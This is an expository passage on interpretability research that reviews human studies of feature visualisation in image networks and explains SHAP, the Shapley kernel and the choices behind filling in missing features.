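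The ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without any references they were close to chance. On Barez and colleagues' measure, the optimised images therefore scored about 30 percentage points, and the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, scored about 40. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and nearly four seconds faster when they answered correctly. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly in 72% of trials with optimised images and 91% with photographs. With one reference image instead of eighteen, the figures were about 65% and 73%.

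Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as particularly interpretable were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, which is some evidence against the suspicion that published visualisations are unrepresentative.

The comparison may seem unfair to optimised images, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural inputs, which seems right. A bigger problem is that the task doesn't distinguish features that activate the channel from features that only appear alongside them. If birds and branches always appear together, a participant who wrongly thinks the channel responds to branches will still pick the right photograph.

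### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which that mistake would matter. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's activity most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For the bird on its branch, they would need to know whether the unit depends on the bird or the branch.

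Five groups of 50 people took the test, four with different kinds of reference images and one with none. The group with optimised images chose correctly 67% of the time, and the group with no reference images 60%. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch all gave 66% or 67%. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible gives 63% without any reference images.

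Optimised images therefore improved performance by about 7 points, but had no real advantage over photographs on this task, where the causal claim predicts one. Photographs also lost the ten-point lead they had in the earlier study. That could mean optimised images are relatively better at showing causes, but the task may have been too hard for any reference image to help much. The two squares sometimes had similar effects on the unit, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. A square of fixed size also can't always cover exactly the part of the picture that matters.

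Both studies used the 2017 recipe. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the covering task with 174 participants, who saw images from MACO, a newer method, images from the older recipe or no visualisation, among other conditions. The kind of visualisation significantly affected how often they chose correctly. Görgün and colleagues also report a user study that favoured VITAL's images over those of earlier methods. The 67% is a result for one recipe, and later recipes may do better. But the units in the 2025 test came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class. People most need visualisations for units in the middle of a network, whose role nobody knows in advance.

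### Larger comparisons and automatic scores

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used Borowski and colleagues' task to test 767 units across nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. For every network, accuracy with photographs was about 80%, and optimised images were less helpful. Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to understand. Optimised images were more helpful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary counterpart, as expected if adversarial noise is part of the problem. Photographs were still far more helpful for both.

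The most worrying result came from a slightly harder version of the task, run on two of the networks, in which the test photographs came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity instead of the very extreme. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were optimised images. People had learned something about the inputs that produce a unit's most extreme responses, but very little about those that produce merely strong ones. The failure may be partly due to the recipe used to optimise the images, which Fel and colleagues found works poorly on recent architectures.

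Human experiments on this scale are expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For a test photograph q, let

d(q) = (average similarity of q to the strongly activating references) − (average similarity of q to the weakly activating references).

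If q⁺ is the photograph that really activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and α is a constant fitted to human data. References that say nothing about the unit make the bracket zero and p = 0.5. The average of p over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. Its correlation with human accuracy on individual units is 0.80, close to the 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The score also passed a harder check, by predicting which untested units 236 new participants would find easy or difficult.

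Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. GoogLeNet scored highest. The scores used photographs as references, so they compare networks rather than ways of making images, but they suggest that the 82% in the first study came from an unusually interpretable network.

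Researchers now score units in language models with a similar prediction test, using written descriptions instead of images. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model writes a description of whatever activates a unit and a prediction task measures how good the description is.

### Whether the network processes optimised images like photographs

Visualisations might fail to help people because they are hard to read, or because the network treats them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for the second problem in GoogLeNet. They optimised images for ten randomly chosen classes, recorded the activity in every layer, and computed its rank correlation with the activity for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled this correlation so that 0 is the typical correlation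 between photographs of different classes and 1 is the typical correlation between photographs of the same class. For example, if these two typical correlations were 0.2 and 0.6 in some layer, a correlation of 0.3 for optimised images would be rescaled to 0.25.

The similarity values were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, an optimised image of a cat and a photograph of a cat produced activity no more alike than photographs of a cat and a pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would give similarly low values, using photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains none of the classes GoogLeNet was trained on. Photographs of the same class in those datasets produced much more similar activity than optimised images and photographs did, except in the last few layers.

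Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This is a little strong, because an image might correctly show that a unit needs pointed ears even if the way the ears are drawn produces unusual activity in early layers. Unusual activity in the middle layers is harder to explain this way. Olah and colleagues describe some of these layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of ears should activate whatever detects ears. The result also covers only the output units of one network.

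A visualisation could pass the check and still mislead. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but it could suggest that the unit responds to cows. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

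### What the highest and lowest points say about a function

The same paper examines what a visualisation could guarantee if the optimisation worked perfectly. Suppose all inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1, and we know exactly which inputs give the unit's highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are. How well can we predict the output for any other input?

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for an unknown function, no rule for predicting outputs from visualisations is guaranteed to do better than guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest outputs. That guess ignores the visualisations and is never wrong by more than half the range. For any function and any such rule, there is a function with the same visualisation on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input.

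The small function shows why. With inputs between 0 and 1, compare

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and g(x1, x2) = min(x1 + x2, 1).

The functions f and g both have their lowest output, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest, 1, at (1, 1), so the same pair of images correctly visualises both. But at (1, 0), f gives 0 and g gives 1 because, roughly speaking, f needs both inputs and g needs only one. Any prediction for (1, 0) based only on the images must therefore be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions.

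Extra knowledge about the function helps less than one might hope.

| What we know about the unit | Can we predict its output? | Can we tell whether the output is nearer the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| It never decreases as inputs grow, or consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
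| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that prediction is not guaranteed to succeed, though it may in some cases. Even weighted sums can be ambiguous. For example, x1 and 1 − x2 are both lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

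The theorems are compatible with people choosing correctly 82% of the time because they describe the worst case, and misleading units may seldom occur in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often they do, but note that their counterexamples are very simple functions that ordinary training could easily produce. They also report that, across 84 GoogLeNet units, people tended to find a unit easier to interpret if its gradient changed direction less in the first steps of optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36 with the angle between steps). This suggests that simpler units are easier to interpret from their maxima, but a second measure of simplicity showed no relation to ease of interpretation.

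The case for using photographs rather than optimised images rests on the experiments with people, not on the theorems. The photographs that activate a unit most are also just inputs where its function is high, and Geirhos and colleagues say that their results extend to such photographs.

### Visualisations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that nobody should use it alone. *Feature Visualization* says that the method will never give a completely satisfactory understanding without other tools, and it checked its guess about the dog-fur unit against photographs. Optimisation can also address questions that a fixed dataset can't, such as how an image would have to change to activate a second unit as well. None of the human studies above tested that use. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend visualisations for exploring a network, together with dataset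 examples, but not for confirming what a unit does.

An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems explains the distinction by analogy with psychology, where researchers who try many analyses and keep the one that gives a significant result have not tested their hypothesis. Similarly, researchers adjust a visualisation recipe until the pictures make sense to them, as Yosinski and colleagues did when they kept four of 300 settings. The pictures may suggest good ideas, but their clarity is not evidence that the units are easy to understand.

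This defence is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because an image that really separated causes from correlates would be evidence in itself and not just a suggestion. Photographs can also provide suggestions. They are easier to obtain than optimised images, and they did about as well or better in the tests that used the 2017 recipe. The strongest case for optimisation is a unit whose top photographs are misleading, such as the channel that seemed to detect dog faces but also responded to flowers.

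### What the shared formula guarantees

If the search finds the input x* that maximises a(x) − λR(x), the derivative of the whole expression is zero there, so the slope of the unit must equal λ times the slope of the regulariser. For the small function with the squared penalty and λ = 0.1, where inputs can be any size and x* is (5, 5), this gives the correct slope for each input, 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.

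The formula also puts a ceiling on the unit's output everywhere else, since no other input can score higher than x*. The best score was 4, so

a(x) ≤ 4 + 0.1(x1² + x2²).

At (2, 1) the ceiling is 4.5, while the true output is 2. Another unit with the same visualisation could give anything from 0 to 4.5 there.

One image is enough to recover the whole function if we know the form of the unit. If we know that it is a ReLU applied to a weighted sum plus a constant, the slopes are its weights, and its output of 9 at (5, 5) means that the constant is 9 − 10 = −1. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a unit deep inside an image network, and the search often stops before it reaches x*. Writing every method as a choice of a, R and λ shows which problem each image is meant to solve, but only experiments can show how well the solution predicts the unit's response to other images.

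## Lundberg and Lee: additive explanations and Shapley values

Olah and colleagues' formula lets a researcher choose any regulariser. Lundberg and Lee were more ambitious about attribution in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They wrote six methods in one form and argued that only one choice of scores within that form is acceptable.

They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. This explanation model, g, takes a list of binary presence variables z′1, ..., z′M instead of pixels or words. If z′i = 1, feature i is present, and if z′i = 0, it is absent. The model adds up one score for each feature that is present:

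g(z′) = φ0 + Σ φi z′i, with i running from 1 to M.

Here φ0 is a constant and φi is the attribution for feature i. A feature can also be a group of pixels, which keeps M small for images. Lundberg and Lee call any method whose explanation has this form an additive feature attribution method.

A network can't process presence variables directly, so each method also needs a mapping that turns a pattern of ones and zeros into a real input. The mapping and the network together give a value function v(S), the output when only the features in the set S are present. For the small function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at the input (2, 1), with absent features set to zero, the subset values are

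v(none) = f(0, 0) = 0, v(x1) = f(2, 0) = 1, v(x2) = f(0, 1) = 0, v(both) = f(2, 1) = 2.

No additive g matches all four outputs. The first three require φ0 = 0, φ1 = 1 and φ2 = 0, so g gives 1 when both features are present, but the network gives 2. The missing 1 is the joint effect of x1 and x2, and additive methods differ in what they do with it.

### Six methods in one form

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the method whose explanations have this form most literally. LIME chooses the g that minimises

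L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

L measures how badly g matches the network near the input x, and Ω is a regulariser that penalises complicated explanations.

1. Remove random subsets of the words, or grey out random patches of the image, to get altered inputs z.
2. Run the network on each altered input.
3. Give each one the weight πx(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
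4. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, using at most K words or patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

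For the small function, suppose that LIME uses each of the four subsets once and halves the weight for every absent feature. Least squares then gives φ0 = −4/9 and scores of (5/3, 2/3). At the input, g predicts 17/9, slightly below the true output of 2, because the fit balances errors across all four subsets. A narrower neighbourhood moves the scores towards the occlusion scores, (2, 1).

Lundberg and Lee fit five more methods to the same form.

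| Method | What an absent feature means | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A deleted word or a greyed-out patch | A weighted linear fit |
| DeepLIFT | The feature takes a reference value | A backward pass that compares activity with a reference level |
| LRP | The feature is zero | A similar backward pass, with all reference activity at zero |
| Shapley regression values | A model retrained without the feature | An average of marginal contributions |
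| Shapley sampling values | Values drawn from the training data | A random sample of marginal contributions |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Much the same as in the previous row | Nearly identical sampling, which its inventors proposed independently |

The form fits some of these methods more loosely than others. LIME compares g with the network on many subsets of features. DeepLIFT, described in full in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), guarantees a match only when all features are present or all are at their reference values. It never checks what g predicts when half of the features are present. Any list of M scores fits the formula, so we learn very little about a method from knowing that it belongs to the class.

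### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee require the scores to have three properties. The first, local accuracy, is completeness with φ0 as the output when no features are present. The LIME explanation above violates it by 1/9 at the input and 4/9 at the baseline.

Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that is absent from the original input, such as a word that doesn't occur in the text. If all features are present, as at (2, 1), it has no effect.

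Consistency requires that if feature i adds at least as much to the output of model f′ as to the output of model f, whichever other features are present, then its score for f′ must be at least as high as its score for f. If the feature's marginal contributions are the same in both models, the rule applies in both directions, so its scores must be equal.

DeepLIFT breaks this rule on the small function. Between (0, 0) and (2, 1), the sum inside the ReLU rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while the output rises by 2. DeepLIFT's basic rule multiplies each input's share of the rise in the sum by 2/3, which gives (4/3, 2/3), the same as Integrated Gradients. If the bias changes from −1 to −2, x2 still adds 0 on its own and 1 when x1 is present, so its score should stay the same. But the output now rises by only 1 while the sum still rises by 3, so DeepLIFT's score for x2 falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

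According to Lundberg and Lee's first theorem, only one set of scores satisfies all three properties. These are the Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a team's earnings among its members:

φi = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. (The equation printed in the paper applies these weights to subsets that already contain i, which can make the scores add up to the wrong total.)

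With two features there are two orders.

| Order | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| x2 first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 3/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are therefore (3/2, 1/2). Each is the feature's effect alone, 1 for the first and 0 for the second, plus half of their joint effect.

### Where the uniqueness comes from

Lundberg and Lee take the theorem from H. Peyton Young, who proved in 1985 that the Shapley values are the only way to divide a cooperative game's proceeds that satisfies three conditions. A cooperative game assigns a payoff to every group of players, just as a value function assigns an output to every subset of features. Two of Young's conditions correspond to local accuracy and consistency. The third, symmetry, requires equal scores for any two features that add the same amount to every subset of the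 other features.

We can follow the argument on the small function. Any value function is a constant plus a sum of effects, one for each subset of features. Here the effects are 1 for x1 alone and 1 for the pair. Deleting the effect of x1 alone doesn't change what x2 adds to any subset, so by consistency x2 keeps its score. Only the pair's effect remains, so the two features are now interchangeable. Symmetry gives them equal scores, and completeness requires those scores to sum to 1, so each is 1/2. Therefore x2 also scores 1/2 in the original function, which leaves 3/2 for x1. With more features, the proof deletes effects one at a time. Any features that belong to every remaining effect are interchangeable and share whatever is left.

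Consistency does not imply symmetry, though Lundberg and Lee leave symmetry off their list because they believe it does. Always adding x1 first, which gives (1, 1), satisfies all three listed properties, and so does always adding x2 first, which gives (2, 0). Fisher, in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, shows that any weighted average over orders also satisfies them, and traces the error to a step in Lundberg and Lee's supplement that assumes the names of features can't affect their scores. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample in which two features with identical contributions receive scores of 2 and 1, and proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry.

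Adding symmetry repairs the theorem, and it is a reasonable requirement for most purposes. But Fisher gives a case against it. Doctors examine an injured arm before they X-ray it. An examination after an X-ray adds almost nothing, so averaging over both orders can understate how much examinations contribute in practice. Someone who knows the usual order might want to give that order more weight.

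Even the corrected theorem requires a fixed value function. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a machine-learning model isn't a cooperative game until someone decides what it outputs when features are absent. Sarpong and Commey list a fixed value function among the theorem's assumptions and note that the unification leaves the choice open. As with Integrated Gradients, the scores depend on the baseline. On the small function, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the subset values to 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the Shapley values to (1, 1).

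Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output given the known values of the features in S, and call the resulting Shapley values SHAP values, for "Shapley additive explanations". Since that average is hard to estimate, their algorithms usually treat the features as independent, or go further and replace the features outside S with their averages.

### The Shapley kernel

LIME fits a linear model, while the Shapley formula averages over orders, and the two don't look related. Lundberg and Lee had already linked them in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which describes LIME's published examples as approximate Shapley values with a different weighting of the samples. The 2017 paper gives the weights for which LIME's kind of regression returns Shapley values exactly. With no penalty Ω and a squared error, a subset of s features gets the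 weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of size s. This is the Shapley kernel. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, which forces g to match the network exactly at those two points. The regression therefore satisfies local accuracy by construction.

We can see why these weights work by comparing the scores of two features, i and j. The regression scores and the Shapley values have the same total, so the two sets of scores are equal if the difference φi − φj is the same in both for every pair of features.

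1. In the Shapley formula, most terms cancel when we subtract φj from φi. What remains is a weighted average of v(S with i) − v(S with j), over all subsets S that contain neither feature. The weight of each S is |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)!.
2. In the regression, the best fit sets the derivative of the squared error to zero, subject to the fixed total. When we subtract the equation for j from the equation for i, every subset that contains both features or neither drops out. This again leaves a weighted average of v(S with i) − v(S with j), now with weights proportional to π(|S| + 1).
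3. The weights add up to 1 in both averages, so they are equal if they are proportional. That requires π(s) to be proportional to (s − 1)! (M − s − 1)!, and writing out C(M, s) in factorials shows that the Shapley kernel is exactly this, times a constant.

For the small function, M = 2 and each single feature has a weight of 1/2. The infinite weights give φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 2, so the regression has to minimise

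½(φ1 − 1)² + ½(φ2 − 0)², subject to φ1 + φ2 = 2.

The two errors have equal weight, so the best solution makes them equal, with φ1 − 1 = φ2. This again gives (3/2, 1/2). Each score is 1/2 more than its feature achieves alone, because least squares divides the joint effect equally between the two features.

LIME's kernel gives less weight to an altered input the further it is from the original, whereas the Shapley kernel gives the most weight to subsets that are nearly full or nearly empty, and weights the two equally. With 15 features, a subset of 1 or 14 features has a weight of 1/15, while a subset of 7 has a weight of 1/25,740. The resulting explanation isn't local in LIME's sense, since inputs with almost everything removed count as much as inputs with almost nothing removed.

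In the first version of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, from May 2017, Lundberg and Lee had proved the result only for up to 10 features. For more features, they had checked it on thousands of random models. While preparing the paper, they found that econometricians had already published an equivalent formulation. The final version refers to a proof in its supplement. Van Batenburg considers this proof more rigorous than the treatment of the first theorem but still incomplete, and replaces it with a full one.

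### Algorithms for SHAP values

Computing exact Shapley values for M features requires a value for each of the 2^M subsets, which is more than a billion subsets for 30 features. Kernel SHAP avoids most of this work by sampling subsets, running the model on each one with the absent features filled in, and solving the weighted regression on the sample. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any model.

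In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) examined how accurate the sampling is. They could not prove that Kernel SHAP is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated runs, so they built a version that is. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset. The original had almost no bias and much less variance than the unbiased version, so they recommend the original. They also found that the estimates converge faster if every sampled subset of features is paired with its complement, the features it leaves out.

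Knowing the type of model allows faster methods. For a linear model with weights wi and independent features, Linear SHAP gives

φi = wi(xi − average of xi).

If f(x) = 2x + 1 and x averages 3, the average output is 7. At x = 5 the score is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, and 7 + 4 gives the correct output, 11. The paper gives φ0 as the model's constant term, here 1, but local accuracy requires it to be the average output, 7.

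Deep SHAP combines Shapley values with DeepLIFT's backward pass. It computes Shapley values separately for each simple component of a network and divides each by the change in the component's input to get a multiplier. It then multiplies these together from the output back to the input, as the chain rule does with derivatives. This is fast, but the result is only an approximation, even for one neuron. If we split the small function into a sum and a ReLU, each step is exact on its own, but Deep SHAP returns (4/3, 2/3) instead of the exact Shapley values (3/2, 1/2).

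*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explains the discrepancy. DeepLIFT's basic rule treats all inputs to a neuron as a single group, computes the group's Shapley value, and divides it among the inputs by their share of the sum. A later DeepLIFT rule uses two groups, one for positive and one for negative contributions. Finer groupings are more accurate, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

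Tree SHAP followed soon after, for ensembles of decision trees, which combine the predictions of many small flowcharts. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) reports that the attribution methods then in use for these models satisfied every property except consistency. Tree SHAP uses the trees' branches to compute the scores without going through every subset of features. In 2022, Chen and colleagues sorted 24 algorithms for Shapley explanations by how they remove features and how they keep the computation manageable.

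### The 2017 experiments

Lundberg and Lee's first experiment tested how efficiently Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. Kernel SHAP gave more accurate estimates than Shapley sampling for the same number of model evaluations, especially with a penalty that favours explanations with few features. LIME's scores could differ significantly from the SHAP values. The gain in efficiency is the least controversial of the experimental results, since Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity.

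Lundberg and Lee recruited people online to explain two simple rules. In one, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. Thirty people divided the score of a patient with both symptoms between the fever and the cough. Whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5, and the second lowers it by 3. Averaged over the two orders, each symptom's Shapley value is (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

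In the other, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earns a dollar for each correct answer by its best member. Fifty-two people divided the $5 among the men. If the first man joins before the second, he adds 5 and the second adds nothing. If the second joins first, he adds 4 and the first adds 1. Each happens in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are (3, 2, 0). Lundberg and Lee found that people's explanations agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The human scores they show are the most common answer in each group, so we can't tell from them how many people gave that answer.

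NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews. The first reviewer in NIPS (2017) praised the theory and Kernel SHAP but objected that Lundberg and Lee had chosen the two stories to favour SHAP. As a counterexample, the reviewer described a neuron that outputs zero unless the input matches a pattern closely enough. When the neuron outputs zero, a person might give every pixel a score of zero, whereas SHAP may give positive scores to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest.

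The small function behaves this way at (2, −1), where its output is 0, as at the baseline. On its own, x1 would raise the output to 1, and x2 then cancels that increase. The Shapley values are (1/2, −1/2). One could defend them as recording two influences that offset each other, but someone who sees that the output did not change may well prefer (0, 0).

Lundberg and Lee assume that a good explanation of a model should match the explanations of people who understand it. A deeper problem is that they asked these people to assign credit, so the study tests whether Shapley values match common ideas about dividing credit. Suppose instead that the patient wants to know whether curing the cough would lower the sickness score. Curing it would raise the score from 2 to 5. Occlusion correctly indicates this by giving each symptom −3, but the Shapley values (1, 1) suggest the opposite to anyone who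 reads them as a prediction.

So the study doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful to a model beyond the credit question. It also used rules that the participants already understood. With a real network, nobody knows the rule in advance, and an explanation may match a person's intuitions because it leaves out something strange about the network.

In the last experiment, Lundberg and Lee took a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits and used each method to choose 20% of the pixels to mask to turn an 8 into a 3. They measured how far the masking shifted the log odds between the two classes, over 20 random images. Methods whose scores were closer to SHAP values did better. For example, a newer version of DeepLIFT did better than the original. Lundberg and Lee added LIME to the comparison after the first reviewer complained that it was missing.

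This is better evidence about the network than the credit-splitting studies provide, but it covers only 20 images and one pair of digits. The comparison was also slightly uneven because DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the layer before the softmax, while SHAP and LIME explained the model's final output. Masking pixels is close to the operation that defines Shapley values, so the test is likely to favour them.

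### Form, numbers and influence

Lundberg and Lee show that six methods share the same form, but the methods can still give different attributions. On the small function with a zero baseline, LIME gives (5/3, 2/3) with the weights used above, DeepLIFT gives (4/3, 2/3), and the exact Shapley values are (3/2, 1/2). If we accept the properties, LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP all have to change. The other three methods already use Shapley's formula, but Shapley regression values retrain the model for every subset, so they too can differ from SHAP values for a single trained model. The theorem gives a reason to replace several of the existing methods with one that estimates Shapley values, but it doesn't show that they were all estimating the same quantity already.

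Shrikumar and colleagues changed DeepLIFT, and they describe the newer rule as a better approximation to Shapley values. They give min(x1, x2) as an example where it helps. With zero references, the older rule assigns all the credit to the smaller input, although the output depends on both. The Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either input alone leaves the output at zero.

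The second NIPS reviewer found local accuracy too restrictive. The additive form has limits that no choice of scores can remove. A classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tone of the whole picture, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that no explanation based on the presence or absence of patches can express this. Additive scores also hide joint effects by design. The pair (3/2, 1/2) would be the same if x1 contributed 3/2 and x2 contributed 1/2, with no joint effect.

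The method has continued to spread despite these objections. van Batenburg reported in October 2025 that the paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar. Citations measure attention more than use, but people also use the method well beyond its original examples. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025), for instance, uses DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values for networks that decode errors. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still presented the uniqueness theorem as the formal sense in which SHAP unifies additive attribution. In 2017, the third reviewer asked whether the framework could also include gradient-based methods such as Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps, which are not among the six methods it covers.

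## How a missing feature is filled in: the choice behind each Shapley value

The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values takes the value function v(S) as given. But a model that takes a person's height and weight as inputs can't run on the height alone, so somebody has to choose a number to enter as the weight. Each way of choosing it defines a different value function, with its own Shapley values.

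### Three ways to fill the gap

Suppose a person is 190 cm tall and we want to remove their weight from a model's input. *Baseline removal* replaces it with the weight from one fixed reference input, such as zero or the average weight. *Marginal removal* replaces it with the weight of someone picked at random from the data, who may be a small child, and averages the model's output over many such picks. *Conditional removal* does the same but picks only from people who are 190 cm tall.

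In the formulas below, x_S stands for the values of the features that are present, x′ for the baseline and X for a random input from the data.

| Removal | v(S) | Other name |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, x′ for the rest) | Single-reference |
| Marginal | average of f(x_S, X for the rest) | Interventional |
| Conditional | average of f(X), given that X_S = x_S | Observational |

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging over missing features conditional on the known ones, but Kernel SHAP usually draws the missing features from their marginal distribution. Sarpong and Commey note that the two resulting value functions agree only if the features are independent.

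To compare all three rules on the function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), suppose half of the data points are (0, 0) and half are (2, 1). The input is (2, 1), where the output is 2.

| Removal | v(none) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | (3/2, 1/2) |
| Marginal | 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 2 | (3/4, 1/4) |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | (1/2, 1/2) |

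When only x1 is present, marginal removal averages f(2, 0) = 1 and f(2, 1) = 2, although (2, 0) never occurs in the data. Conditional removal uses only the data with x1 = 2, where the output is always 2.

The marginal scores are exactly half the baseline scores because marginal Shapley values are baseline Shapley values averaged over baselines drawn at random from the data (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*). Here half of those baselines are (0, 0) and the other half are the input itself. When the input is its own baseline, every feature gets a score of zero.

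### A feature that copies another

The disagreement is easiest to judge when the model ignores one of the features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take f(x1, x2) = x1, where x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x2 always equals x1. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to 1/2.

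Under conditional removal, knowing either feature raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and knowing the other as well adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so the scores are (1/4, 1/4). Under marginal removal, x1 remains a fair coin after x2 is set to 1, so the expected output stays at 1/2. Only setting x1 changes the expected output, so the scores are (1/2, 0).

Conditional removal thus gives half of the credit to a feature that the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues explain that this doesn't violate the Shapley property that a player who never contributes scores zero, because the property applies to the value function v, not the model f. In the conditional value function, x2 does contribute, since v(x2) is 1 and v(none) is 1/2. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude from such cases that having so many different Shapley values makes the uniqueness result meaningless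 for explaining models.

### The case for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues defend (1/2, 0) with a causal argument. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The two coins may always match in the world, but anyone can enter a 1 and a 0, and the output will depend only on those numbers. To find the effect of setting some inputs, we should fix them and let the others vary as they usually do, without adjusting them to match the fixed ones. This method, marginal removal, doesn't require knowing why the features are correlated.

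On this view, the approximation in Lundberg and Lee's software corrects an error in their theory, and researchers who estimate the conditional distribution more accurately make SHAP worse.

Janzing and colleagues tested marginal and conditional removal on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data. They took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from its average, and marginal removal came much closer to it. But this formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the test measured how far conditional scores are from marginal ones. It doesn't show which of the two we should want.

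Sundararajan and Najmi raise a more practical problem with the obvious way to estimate a conditional average, which is to use the training examples that match the input on the features in S. If the measurements are precise, the input itself may be the only match. Then whichever feature is added first identifies the input and gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same score, whatever the model does.

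They demonstrated the problem on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten measurements, but conditional removal gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten scores identical. Averaging over similar patients instead of exact matches helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients must be.

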